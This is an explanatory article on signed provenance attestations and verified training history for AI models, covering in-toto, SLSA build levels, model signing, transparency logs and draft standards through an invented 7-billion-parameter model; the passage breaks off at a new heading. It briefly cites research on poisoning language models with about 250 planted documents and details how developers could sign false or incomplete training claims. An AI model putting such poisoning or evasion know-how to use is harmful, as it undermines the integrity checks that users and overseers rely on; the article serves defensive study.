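# Signed provenance attestations and verified training history for AI models

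## What is a provenance attestation, and what is a training history?

A provenance attestation for an AI model is a signed statement about the model's provenance, or how its developer made it. It states which data and code the developer used in training, which weights the training started from, and how much computation it took. The claimant, usually the developer, signs the statement and answers for its content. The verifier, who may be a customer choosing a model, an auditor or a regulator, checks it. Verifiers want these statements because a finished language model is a very large file of numbers, and nobody can tell which texts shaped those numbers just by reading them.

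The practice comes from software engineering, where many people handle a program on its way from the programmer to the user. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes how intruders got into the build environment of CCleaner, a free clean-up tool for computers, and put a backdoor into a version that users downloaded more than 2 million times. Similarly, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that uses it, and that public model hubs such as Hugging Face don't indicate that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training. It counts the datasets, the model's source code, the machine-learning frameworks and, sometimes, another previously trained model as inputs to a model.

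### Digests, signatures and identities

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file, computed with a cryptographic hash function. The most common one, SHA-256, takes a file of any length and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one bit in a 14-gigabyte file of weights produces an entirely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. For a dataset spread over many files, a developer can hash each file and then hash the list of results. The digest of a large dataset reveals practically nothing about its content, such as whether it consists of novels or hospital files, but someone who holds the digest can later confirm that a dataset on offer is the one that was hashed. A developer can therefore publish a digest in advance as a commitment, a value that fixes hidden data so that its owner cannot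 swap in other data unnoticed.

A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer generates two matching keys, keeps the private one secret and shares the public one. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

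The public key is only a long number, so the verifier still has to learn whose it is. Commonly, an authority the verifier already trusts issues a certificate that ties the key to a signing identity, which is the name of a person, an organisation or an automated service. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, presents a format for signing AI models that accepts bare keys, self-signed certificates, a company's own certificates, or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With keyless signing, the signer logs in through an identity provider, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account, and the verifier checks for the expected account and provider instead of keeping a list of keys. An OMS signature covers a list of files and their digests, so one signature can protect weights, configuration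 files and datasets together. The format has room for further fields about training data or hardware, but at its launch Maruseac and colleagues still described support for these as future work.

### Inside an in-toto attestation

A signature directly on a file carries very little meaning. It may mean "we made this" or "this passed our tests", and the signer and verifier have to agree separately on which. In an attestation, the claimant writes out the meaning. The signature then shows only who created the attestation, according to SLSA's *Software attestations*. (SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines for protecting software on its way from source code to user.) Makers of secure processors use "attestation" differently, to mean a report on which code a chip is running.

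The most common format for these statements comes from the open-source project in-toto, whose attestations consist of nested layers.

The outermost layer is the envelope, which holds the message, a label for the type of message, and one or more signatures. SLSA recommends an envelope format called DSSE. According to Sigstore's *package dsse*, the signer signs a string made up of the marker "DSSEv1", the length of the type label, the label, the length of the message, and the message. For in-toto statements, the label is always "application/vnd.in-toto+json", according to Google Cloud's *Class InTotoStatement (2.95.0)*. The label has 28 characters, so the signed string starts with "DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json". Because the signature also covers the label and the two lengths, an attacker cannot pass off a signed message as a different type.

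The envelope contains the statement, a short text in JSON (a common notation for structured data) that binds the claim to particular files. In-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a field for the statement's own version and a list called the subject, in which each entry gives one or more digests of a file and, optionally, a name. A verifier matches an attestation to a file by digest alone, so renaming a model doesn't break the link to its attestation or let one model's attestation pass for another's.

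The statement also contains the predicate, which is the claim about the subject, and a predicate type, which identifies the scheme that the claimant followed in writing the predicate. The type matters because in-toto doesn't prescribe what a predicate contains. Existing types cover code reviews, test results, lists of components, and logs of the processes, network connections and file accesses that a monitoring tool observed during a build. If no existing type fits, SLSA recommends creating a new one. In-toto's maintainers review proposals for its official list, but developers can also use types that aren't on it.

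### Layouts, links and SLSA

The free-form predicate came later. The original design, by Torres-Arias and colleagues, centers on the layout, a signed file in which the owner of a software project sets out the production steps in advance. For each step, the layout lists the keys of those who may carry it out (called functionaries), the command they should run, the expected input and output files, and the number of functionaries who must independently report the same result. The layout also has an expiry date. As each functionary works, a tool writes a link, which is a signed record of the command, the digests of the input files ("materials") and output files ("products"), and by-products such as error messages.

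In the paper's running example, a project owner named Diana defines three steps called "tag", "build" and "package". Her layout requires the source file entering "build" to match the one that left "tag". The user's software first checks Diana's signature and the layout's expiry date, then checks that every step has enough properly signed links, and then compares digests across steps. If someone swapped the source file between "tag" and "build", its digest in the products of "tag" differs from its digest in the materials of "build", and verification fails. Finally, the software runs any extra inspections Diana prescribed. By the paper's own count, the in-toto deployments at three organisations could have addressed between 83 and 100 per cent of historical supply-chain attacks.

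An AI developer could write a layout of this kind for a training pipeline, authorising one team to prepare the dataset and another to train, and requiring the training step to start from exactly the files that the data team produced. However, in-toto's *Getting started* explains that a link records only the files that the functionary lists when running the standard tool. The tool does not monitor the step itself, so an unlisted file that the command read leaves no trace in the link, and a listed file appears there even if the command never opened it. The main security analysis by Torres-Arias and colleagues also assumes that there are no rogue developers, and they treat a dishonest functionary like a stolen key. Whoever holds enough keys for a step can forge its links, and whoever holds the project owner's key can rewrite the layout. A company that attests to its own training run ordinarily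 controls all of these keys.

SLSA defines a predicate type called Provenance, which is stored in an ordinary in-toto statement. In it, the build platform, the system that verifiers trust to run a build, records how it produced a file. Many people know in-toto only from this use. SLSA (2023) published a primer by in-toto's maintainers, who had met users surprised to learn that the project also included layouts and a procedure for checking them.

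Three other kinds of record are easy to confuse with attestations. An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software that went into a system. A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits, and often, briefly, its training data. A transparency log is a public record where anyone can see entries being added and nobody can remove one unnoticed. Signers use it to show that a signature existed at a given time.

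### Training as a sequence of steps

The behaviour of a language model depends on its weights, also called parameters, the numbers with which the program processes its input. Training starts from some set of weights, W₀. The developer either draws these from a random-number generator or takes them from an existing model. Software cuts the training text into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and groups the tokens into batches. At each step the computers run one batch through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and shift the weights slightly in a direction that reduces the error. In symbols:

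Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, Bₜ, s)

Bₜ is the batch at step t, s stands for settings such as the size of the shift, and U is the update rule in the training code. After T steps the developer has the final weights W_T. With 2 trillion tokens and batches of 4 million tokens, T is 500,000. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so a different batch early on can change all the weights that follow. Developers commonly train the final weights further on smaller, chosen datasets (fine-tuning), which continues the chain with other data.

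A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, usually together with the running averages that most update rules need to resume. At two bytes per weight, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes. A developer who keeps a copy every 1,000 steps of a 500,000-step run has 500 checkpoints, with 7 terabytes of weights alone. The data order is the sequence in which the training examples reach the model. Developers normally shuffle the data, and the shuffle depends on a random seed, a number from which a generator computes a series of random-looking values. The same generator with the same seed produces the same series, so anyone who knows the seed and the code can reconstruct the data order and, if the model began from random weights, W₀ as well.

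A model's training history is the starting weights, data, data order, code, settings and computation that actually produced its final weights. The training transcript is the record the developer kept of this history, consisting of checkpoints, data order, seeds, code and settings. A transcript may have gaps, and its owner may have edited it.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes putting parts of this record into in-toto predicates, signing them through Sigstore and binding them to the model's digest. It sorts training claims into six groups: the data, with versions and sampling rules; the code; the software environment; the settings and seeds; the type of processor and its drivers; and details of the run, such as start and end times and a checksum of the logs. The groups have no entry for the starting weights or the total amount of computation, although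 a buyer or a regulator may care about both. The four-page position paper includes a plan for an evaluation but no results yet.

### An invented claim with seven assertions

A single invented example will serve throughout. A developer releases a language model of 7 billion parameters, which it says it trained on 2 trillion tokens, and signs an attestation with seven assertions:

1. This is the signed file.
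2. The training code was this commit (a snapshot of the source code, with an identifier that works as a digest).
3. Training used the dataset with this digest.
4. Training used nothing else.
5. Training began from random weights.
6. Training took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.
7. The dataset holds no medical records.

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that fills nearly all of a training run; the figure follows from the numbers of parameters and tokens by a standard rule of thumb. Without its envelope, and with shortened digests, the attestation could look like this:

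```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "example-7b.weights",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9c41e0..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "<training claim, version 0.1>",
  "predicate": {
    "parameters": 7.0e9,
    "code": { "gitCommit": "4be1d7..." },
    "dataset": {
      "name": "corpus-v3",
      "tokens": 2.0e12,
      "digest": { "sha256": "e07a52..." }
    },
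    "otherInputs": "none",
    "startingWeights": "random",
    "trainingFLOP": 8.4e22,
    "datasetExcludes": ["medical records"]
  }
}
```

The two type fields in the listing contain descriptions in angle brackets where a real file would have web addresses. The predicate type and the model are invented.

The subject contains only the file's identity, which any verifier who has downloaded the model can check by recomputing the digest and comparing. The other six assertions are in the predicate, and the format treats them alike even though they are quite different kinds of claim. The code commit and the dataset digest identify things that the developer could hand over for comparison. The FLOP figure is a total over the whole run. "No medical records" describes the content of a dataset that the verifier may never see. "Nothing else" and "random weights" are completeness claims that no further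 dataset and no earlier model had any part in the training. The attestation records them as "none" and "random", which the developer typed in.

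## What does a valid signature on a training claim prove?

Suppose an insurance company wants the invented 7-billion-parameter model to draft replies to customers. It downloads the weights and the signed attestation from a public hub, and its software runs four checks in roughly the order that *Signing ML Artifacts* recommends. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, published the paper after CoSAI's governing board approved it in September 2025.

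### Checking the signature, step by step

The software first checks whether the signer named in the certificate, such as the developer's release team, is on the insurer's list of accepted signers. A stranger who signs his own model with his own key and uploads it under a familiar name fails this check because he isn't on the list, even though his signature is valid. The check doesn't detect a thief who signs with the release team's key.

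Next, the software checks the signature. If the signature is valid, nobody has edited the attestation since the developer signed it, for instance by deleting "medical records" from the list of exclusions.

The software then recomputes the SHA-256 digest of the 14-gigabyte file and compares it with the one in the attestation (9c41e0...). A match shows that neither the hub nor anyone who broke into it altered the weights after the developer signed. CoSAI recommends this check right after the download and ideally again just before loading the weights into memory, since someone could change the file on the insurer's disks in between.

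Finally, the software compares the predicate with the insurer's policy, which might accept only models that started from random weights and were trained without medical records. CoSAI's examples are a rule against models trained on untrusted data and a ban on pickle, a file format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that can allow, quarantine or block a model. A model with missing claims stays in quarantine until someone supplies the evidence. A policy check rules out models whose developers declared something unacceptable or declared nothing. However, it doesn't show that the starting weights were random, because it only checks that the attestation uses the word "random", as the rule requires.

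### From "A says P" to P

After all four checks, the insurer knows that the developer, or someone with the developer's key, asserts P about the file with digest 9c41e0... To conclude that P is true, the insurer must also assume that the developer asserts P only if it is true. That assumption holds if the developer knew whether P was true and reported it honestly, but the four checks provide no evidence about either condition.

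CoSAI doesn't consistently separate proof of who made a claim from proof that the claim is true. In one passage, it says consumers can attribute everything under the signature to the producer, which is correct. In another, it says that once the signature proves valid, "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation". That also requires trusting the signer. CoSAI does tell consumers to decide beforehand whether they do, but it treats this as a single decision covering everything the signer might assert.

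A developer has better evidence for some of its assertions than for others. The release team knows the digest of the weights because a program has just computed it. For the code commit, the team relies on the logs of a run that may have stopped and restarted many times. Nobody has read the 2 trillion tokens, which would take one person more than 11,000 years at 250 words a minute, day and night, so "no medical records" can mean, at best, that a filter removed the records it detected.

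Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for this problem in a different setting, the evidence that engineers collect about the work of AI coding agents. Each source of evidence gets a profile, fixed independently of the source, of the properties it is able to establish. For a piece of evidence e:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

When a piece of evidence is offered to establish several properties, only those listed in its source's profile count. Under this rule, the program that hashes the weights could vouch for their digest but not for the absence of medical records from the training data, even if one signature covered both claims. Koch presents this as a design and doesn't claim that it has been shown to work in production.

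Honesty affects the value of a signature in a way that Bayes' rule makes precise. Let T mean that the claim is true and S that the developer signs it. Then:

Pr(T | S) / Pr(not T | S) = [Pr(S | T) / Pr(S | not T)] × [Pr(T) / Pr(not T)]

Suppose the insurer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the dataset holds no medical records. It thinks the developer would certainly sign the claim if it were true, and would sign it half the time if it were false. The signature raises the odds to 8 to 1, and the probability from 80 to 89 per cent. If the developer would sign either way, the odds stay at 4 to 1, however strong the cryptography. SLSA is not designed to catch a dishonest producer. If a neutral platform or a secure chip signs in the developer's place, the insurer must still assume that this signer is less likely to sign a false claim than a true one.

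### The claimant model

CoSAI tries to deter false claims by holding producers accountable for what they sign. In its "claimant model", a producer signs three kinds of claims. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about it, such as a test score. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". In the invented attestation, the file's identity is an integrity claim. The code, dataset, starting weights, FLOP figure and absence of other inputs are provenance claims, and "no medical records" is a property claim, though it is about the dataset. Consumers choose which identities to trust, and can trust a claimant less after learning that it made a false claim.

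Trillian's *Claimant Model*, from the documentation of an open-source program for running transparency logs, defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a verifier checks whether it is true, and an arbiter deals with claimants the verifier catches making false claims. "Verifier" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this field, so an insurer that has only checked a signature is a believer. In Trillian's example, the claimant is a certificate authority, which claims that the owner of a web domain authorised it to certify a key. The browser is the believer, and it connects because it accepts the claim. Only the domain's owner, the verifier, can tell whether the claim is true. The browser's maker, the arbiter, can remove a bad authority from its list of trusted ones.

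CoSAI's paper has claimants and believers, but it doesn't assign anyone to find false claims. It introduces the sanction with the words "If it turns out", and it comes closest to naming a verifier when it suggests that model hubs may validate claims independently. It doesn't explain how a hub would validate a claim about training. Trillian allows believers to act on a claim before anyone has checked it if the stakes are low and the claimant has a good reputation, but only if a verifier gets to see every claim that believers rely on.

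The sanction depends on this. A developer who gains G from a false claim, and loses L if someone exposes it, has a financial reason to stay honest only if

p × L > G

where p is the probability of exposure. If a false "no medical records" wins a contract worth $10 million and exposure would cost $200 million, p has to exceed 5 per cent. When the developer alone holds the data and the logs, p may depend on little more than a leak or a lawsuit.

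Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a tutorial that CoSAI links to, includes a form on which a system's designer names a verifier for each part of a claim. In its example, an imaginary manufacturer called PhoneCo issues a software update. PhoneCo's security team checks the update's hash and makes sure that no two updates share a version number, and an outside security company searches the update for malware. On a form for the invented AI model, the buyer could be named as the verifier of the file's digest, but only the developer could be named for the other six assertions. The security company can do its check because any malware would be in the update itself, whereas the model's weights don't come with a readable list of what went into them.

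A claimant can sometimes sensibly check its own claims. Sigsum's *Claimant model* describes a publisher that signs a file's checksum and claims that nobody else produced the data. Only the publisher can verify this, and the only penalty for a false claim is damage to its reputation. But if the claim is false, someone else is probably using the publisher's key, so the publisher is the victim and wants to find out. By contrast, a developer that signs a false training claim usually benefits from it.

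Trillian requires every claim to be falsifiable. *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Santoro and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft by Google employees, defines this in practical terms. If a bug or a malicious change makes a security or privacy claim false, there must be a high risk that someone independent will discover it. The claim "Training used the dataset with this digest" is logically falsifiable, but it does badly on this practical test as long as the developer keeps its records private. The draft's five levels of transparency range from a publicly available program to a formal proof of its security properties, and none describes a training run.

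### What signing does achieve

Signing protects buyers against a dishonest or hacked hub. CoSAI calls the risk of a distributor altering a model "completely eliminated". That is right if buyers insist on a signature from the expected developer. However, a hub could still serve an outdated version with its genuine signature, and buyers would notice only if their policy specified a version. NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalogue with a signature since March 2025. Insiders at the developer can also tamper with a model between training and release, so CoSAI recommends an attestation at the end of training and another at publication.

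A signature also ties a statement to the party that signed it. The maker of an unsigned model card can claim that someone else edited it, but a developer that signed "no medical records" can disown the statement only by arguing that someone misused its key. This lets a customer or regulator hold the developer to its exact words. A signature helps a developer show that someone else altered a model, but if the developer's own statement was false, the signature is evidence against the developer. CoSAI's conclusion that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is therefore hard to follow.

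Attestations also speed up incident response. If researchers find harmful text planted in corpus-v3, a company that runs forty models can search their attestations for the corpus's digest, e07a52..., and withdraw the affected models the same day. The search will miss any model whose developer concealed its use of corpus-v3.

### Four ways a signed claim can be false

Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists reasons a claimant might make a false claim: bugs, human error, greed, a disloyal employee, coercion by a third party, and intruders who steal keys or change the claimant's code. The signature is equally valid in each case. The invented attestation could be false in four ways.

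Even if the signature is valid, the developer may never have trained on the dataset. Suppose it hashes corpus-v3 correctly and enters e07a52... in the attestation, but the training computers read an older collection because a configuration file pointed to the wrong folder, or because the developer wanted to hide what it used. Every check still passes, and a buyer who receives corpus-v3 and hashes it gets the same digest. That digest identifies the dataset but doesn't show that the weights were trained on it. The digest of the weights, 9c41e0..., doesn't show this either, because the buyer can't calculate it from e07a52... without doing the training.

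The developer may have used the dataset but described it wrongly. Suppose corpus-v3 did go into the model and its digest is correct, but the filter missed several thousand scanned letters from hospitals. The claim "no medical records" is then false, perhaps without anyone at the developer knowing. Someone with a copy of corpus-v3 could discover the error by searching it, but the copy would not reveal whether the developer had trained on a different dataset.

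The developer may have left out an input or an earlier stage of training. It might have used corpus-v3 plus 20 billion tokens of answers from a competitor's model, or started from an existing model's weights and recorded the starting weights as "random". C2PA is a standard for signed records about media files, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* treats a model's inputs as a list of "ingredients" with digests. A fine-tuned model has two, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and each checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the training data. If a developer deletes the base model from the list, the record looks like that of a model with only one ingredient. A missing chain of checkpoints wouldn't raise suspicion either, because C2PA accepts a record for the final model alone if the developer kept no checkpoints or won't release a version based on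 them.

The developer may instead have written the record after the fact. Suppose it trained the model in January and kept poor notes. In June a customer asks for an attestation, and an engineer reconstructs one from folder names and memory, or picks the dataset that will please the customer. The entries may be right, but the customer wrongly assumes they were recorded during the run. A date in the predicate would not help, since the engineer would type that in too.

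### Why completeness claims are the hardest

"Training used nothing else" and "training began from random weights" assert an absence. To support "training used corpus-v3", a developer can at least produce the files and the logs of computers reading them. For "nothing else" it has no file to produce, because the claim covers everything outside the dataset:

For every dataset D other than corpus-v3, training did not use D.

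One counterexample refutes the claim that a model had no undeclared training, but no number of failed searches proves it. Laurie and colleagues rely on the same principle for software, where testing can show that bugs or backdoors are present but never that they are absent. Undeclared training can also be small. An extra 20 billion tokens, 1 per cent of the declared amount, would take 5,000 steps in a run of 500,000.

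The claim that corpus-v3 contains "no medical records" is also negative, but it covers a fixed collection. Anyone with a copy of the corpus and a definition of a medical record can, in principle, search all of it, which isn't possible for everything a developer might have used.

A claim that something was absent from training can be replaced with a complete account of what happened, from the starting weights W₀ through every update and its batch to the final weights W_T. If every step starts exactly where the previous one ended, there is no room for any other training. But someone has to establish the whole chain, and a gap of a few thousand steps leaves room for a hidden dataset. Publishing the random seed doesn't by itself prove that training started from random weights, because the rest of the chain is needed to show that the W₀ from this seed led to the released model.

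The entry "otherInputs: none" is also too vague. Trillian requires that a reader be able to derive the claim from the signed statement alone, and this entry fails that test. A reader can't tell whether "otherInputs" includes a second model that scored web pages for quality while the developer compiled the corpus, text in corpus-v3 that another model wrote, or earlier trial runs that helped the developer choose its settings. A developer could honestly enter "none" on a narrow reading while its customer assumes a broad one.

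### What transparency logs and SCITT add

With signatures alone, a developer can tell one customer that its model began from random weights and tell another that it fine-tuned an existing model. Both attestations would verify, and neither customer would see the other's. A similar problem led to logs for software. *How to design a verifiable system*, from transparency.dev, points out that a signature doesn't reveal when someone has stolen a manufacturer's key and sent a malicious update to a single target. Publicity also changes a claimant's incentives. Trillian's longer guide suggests that someone might coerce a claimant into making a false claim that only one believer would see, but that a false claim in public view would lead to an investigation.

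SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is a general design for such logs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main standards body for internet protocols, published the document as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. A claimant submits a signed statement to a transparency service, which checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a signed receipt.

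The receipt contains a proof that the statement is in the log. In a common design, called a Merkle tree, the service hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the service supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the reader recomputes the root. The proof needs 3 hashes for a log with 8 entries and 20 for a log with a million.

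The log adds a date that doesn't depend on the claimant's word, but readers have to trust the service's clock. If a developer registers the digest of corpus-v3 before training and the attestation immediately after training, it cannot have picked the dataset later to please a customer. It could register five datasets in advance and then name whichever suits it, but anyone who reads the log would find all five. The order of entries is less informative because, as Birkholz and colleagues warn, it may not match the order in which claimants signed their statements.

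A log also prevents developers from silently retracting a statement, because the original remains even if they register a correction. Everyone with access sees the same sequence of statements, so the two customers could find each other's attestations. These benefits depend on developers registering their statements, and they may register only some or none. Birkholz and colleagues therefore consider it important that users reject statements without a receipt from a service they trust.

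Logs generally do not check whether a statement is true. The log service has to check the signature, the issuer's identity and certain header fields, but it treats the statement as opaque, and a claimant may encrypt it or register only a hash. Operators may add rules about the content of some types of statement, but those rules would apply to the text of a training claim and not to the training. Birkholz and colleagues say that issuers can make false statements, intentionally or not, and that registration proves only who issued them.

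A log is enough for web certificates because domain owners know which certificates they ordered and can spot one they didn't. Training claims have no reader with comparable knowledge. An author who finds a dataset's hash, e07a52..., in a log cannot tell from it whether the dataset contains her novel. If the developer registered only a hash of its attestation, she cannot even see what the developer claimed. A log makes claims easier to find, but readers still need independent evidence to recognise a false one.

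### A draft standard for the whole life of a model

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) applies signed statements to every stage from the training data to the model's answers. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual Internet-Draft on 31 March 2026. Sharif intended it for the standards track, but Internet-Drafts are works in progress without the IETF's endorsement, and this one's stated expiry date, 2 October 2026, has passed.

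In Sharif's design, the provider hashes every training document, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs a record that contains the root. A second signed record covers the weights and includes the digest of the training-data record. Further records cover compressed versions of the model and its deployment, and the provider also signs each answer. For a full check, a verifier starts with an answer and follows the chain back, checking every signature and every record's reference to the previous one.

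Sharif's sample record describes 15 million documents with 1.2 trillion tokens. The table shows what the full check covers and what an outsider with more access could do.

| Claim in the training-data record | What the full check covers | What an outsider could do with more access |
|---|---|---|
| Root digest of the corpus | Signature | Recompute it from a full copy, or test one document with a proof from the provider |
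| Number of documents and tokens | Signature | Count them in a full copy |
| "All licensed" | Signature | Research the licences, given a full copy |
| Screening for poisoned data flagged no documents | Signature | Repeat the screening on a full copy, if the provider discloses its settings |
| These data produced these weights (implied by the weight record's reference) | Signatures and matching digests | Nothing that the draft provides for |

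Only the signer performs the full check on any of these claims. The test of a single document comes closest to an outside check. Given the document and a proof of about 24 digests, an outsider can confirm that the document is in the corpus behind the root without seeing the rest. But the provider has to generate the proof, which shows only that the document was in the corpus, not that training used it. The draft has no corresponding proof of absence, so an author can't use it to confirm that her novel is not in the corpus.

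The sample record's entry on poisoned data (documents that an attacker plants to manipulate a model) is weak evidence even from an honest provider. It describes the screening method only as "statistical outlier detection". Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model of any size. That is 0.0017 per cent of a corpus of 15 million documents. For licences, the record gives an audit date but doesn't name the auditor. Only the deployment record, created long after training has finished, has a place for evidence from secure hardware.

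Sharif's draft lists several threats to training data, including providers who claim "without cryptographic proof" that their data meet quality or licensing standards. Its remedy is for the provider to sign the claim. The draft's security section covers stolen keys, quantum computers and manipulated timestamps, but not a provider who signs a false claim.

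## What do SLSA's build levels guarantee when the build is a training run?

In Sharif's draft, the provider that trains the model also signs the records about it. SLSA instead has the build platform write the provenance and sign it with a key that the tenant, the person or team that starts the build, shouldn't be able to reach. If a training run counts as a build, the statement about corpus-v3 could come from the system that did the training instead of the team that wants to sell the model.

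### Build levels 0 to 3

SLSA describes every build in the same way. A tenant requests a build and supplies parameters. The platform's control plane, which manages builds, interprets the parameters, fetches the first inputs and starts a separate environment to run the tenant's steps. Those steps may fetch more inputs, and they produce one or more output files. Version 1.2 of the specification grades builds from level 0, which requires nothing, to level 3.

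At level 1, the platform automatically produces provenance that identifies the output by its digest and describes how the platform built it. The provenance may be incomplete and unsigned. It helps against mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that never reached the official repository, but SLSA calls it "trivial to bypass or forge", so it doesn't stop an attacker.

At level 2, the build must run on a hosted platform rather than someone's workstation, and the platform signs the provenance so that any tampering after the build can be detected. Tampering during the build may still be easy. The platform must have some control to stop tenants from changing the provenance, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. This is because level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as an employee who could be fired.

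Level 3 is designed to stop a tenant who attacks the platform, an intruder with a tenant's password, or another customer on the same machines. The tenant's build steps must not have access to the signing key. Each build gets a new environment, builds that run at the same time must not influence one another, and no build may plant false files in a cache that another build reads. Forging the provenance then requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers' abilities.

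According to the specification, level 3 ensures only that a "well-intentioned build" runs securely, and it doesn't cover a malicious insider at the platform. SLSA also isn't designed to catch a dishonest producer. Its example is SpySheriff, a malicious program that its makers offered as protection against spyware. SLSA may make the malice easier to find if such a program is open source, but it has no solution for closed-source software.

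An honest producer can also end up with accurate records of a malicious product. In December 2024, an attacker put malicious code into four versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for image-recognition models. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) from PyPI, the public index that distributes Python packages, the attacker compromised the project's automated workflows on GitHub and then its upload token, a credential that works like a password. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first two versions appeared on 4 and 5 December, and that one stayed online for about 12 hours. On 7 December, the attacker uploaded the other two without going through GitHub's build service.

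For the versions that came out of the compromised workflow, a provenance record naming the Ultralytics repository, its workflow and GitHub's platform could have been true in every field. A user who required such a record could have rejected the later two versions, since no build on the expected platform had produced them. PyPI also lists the ability to audit the attack among the things that went right. Similarly, if someone plants harmful text in corpus-v3 before a model is trained on it, an accurate level 3 record gives the correct digest of the poisoned corpus.

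### The provenance fields, filled in for the invented model

If the developer's training cluster issued SLSA Provenance for the 7-billion-parameter model, the statement could look like this, again with descriptions in place of web addresses:

```
{
  "_type": "<in-toto Statement, version 1>",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "example-7b.weights",
    "digest": { "sha256": "9c41e0..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "<SLSA Provenance, version 1>",
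  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "<language-model pretraining, version 1>",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "<training code>",
        "ref": "release-7b",
        "dataset": "corpus-v3",
        "startingWeights": "random",
        "seed": 1234
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "accelerators": 128,
        "machineGroup": "cluster-b"
      },
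      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "training code",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be1d7..." } },
        { "name": "corpus-v3",
          "digest": { "sha256": "e07a52..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "<developer's training cluster>" }
    }
  }
}
```

The buildType identifies a template that defines how to start the build and how to read the other fields. Platforms often have their own templates because their interfaces differ. Here, the template would define, for instance, how to read "random" and the seed.

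The externalParameters are the values the tenant controls. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the platform must record them and the verifier must check them. At level 3 they must be complete, meaning that an outside party has no other way to influence the build. The insurer would compare them with the values it expects and reject any field it doesn't recognise. For open-source software, a verifier would naturally expect the code to come from the project's official repository. SLSA also suggests accepting the first version of a package and looking for changes in later ones. Neither approach works well for a model that a company trains once from private data, so the insurer would probably have to ask the developer which values to expect.

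The platform sets the internalParameters, which here are the number of accelerators (GPUs or similar processors) and the group of machines. GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* likewise uses the field for the name and type of the machine that ran the job. Under SLSA, these values are optional and need not be verified, because anyone who accepts the provenance already trusts the platform.

The resolvedDependencies field lists the files that the build fetched, with their digests. A parameter may contain the name "corpus-v3", but the corpus's digest, e07a52..., belongs in this list. The list's completeness is "best effort" even at level 3. At level 2, the tenant may write the list. The level 3 rules require the control plane to generate or verify every field, but they carry over the exceptions from level 2 and don't make clear whether the tenant can still supply dependencies. The platform's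 documentation is supposed to identify any fields the tenant can supply.

The last field, builder.id, identifies the build platform. It covers everything a verifier has to trust for the build to run faithfully and the record to be correct, including the hardware and the people who operate it. Version 1.0 of the format removed an earlier field about completeness, so a reader now has to infer from builder.id how complete the rest of the record is.

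The seven assertions from the developer's original attestation fit into this format unevenly:

| Assertion | Place in SLSA Provenance | What level 3 requires |
|---|---|---|
| This is the signed file | subject | The platform signs, but the tenant's steps may supply the digest |
| Code commit | Name in externalParameters, digest in resolvedDependencies | Complete parameters |
| Dataset digest | resolvedDependencies | Best effort |
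| Nothing else | None; the reader infers it from the list | Best effort |
| Random starting weights | externalParameters, if the tenant can choose them | Complete parameters, but not a complete list of what the code fetched |
| 8.4 × 10²² FLOP | None | Nothing |
| No medical records | None | Nothing |

The developer could add its own fields for the last two, but level 3 has no rule about how a platform would establish them. Level 3 also gives little support for "nothing else". SLSA's parsing rules treat an empty list the same as a missing one, so a platform can't use an empty list to declare that a build had no dependencies. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the list of dependencies, which is the part of the record that an author, a hospital or a competitor would want to read. The platform has to disclose every parameter through which a tenant can influence the run, but if the training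 program downloads another 20 billion tokens, the list of dependencies can stay the same without violating level 3.

Because of the exception for the file's own digest, the tenant's program could download finished weights, do no training, and report 9c41e0... as its output. With open-source software, someone can read the code at the listed commit and see the download. If the developer keeps its training code private, the insurer has only the commit's identifier.

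### Treating training as a build

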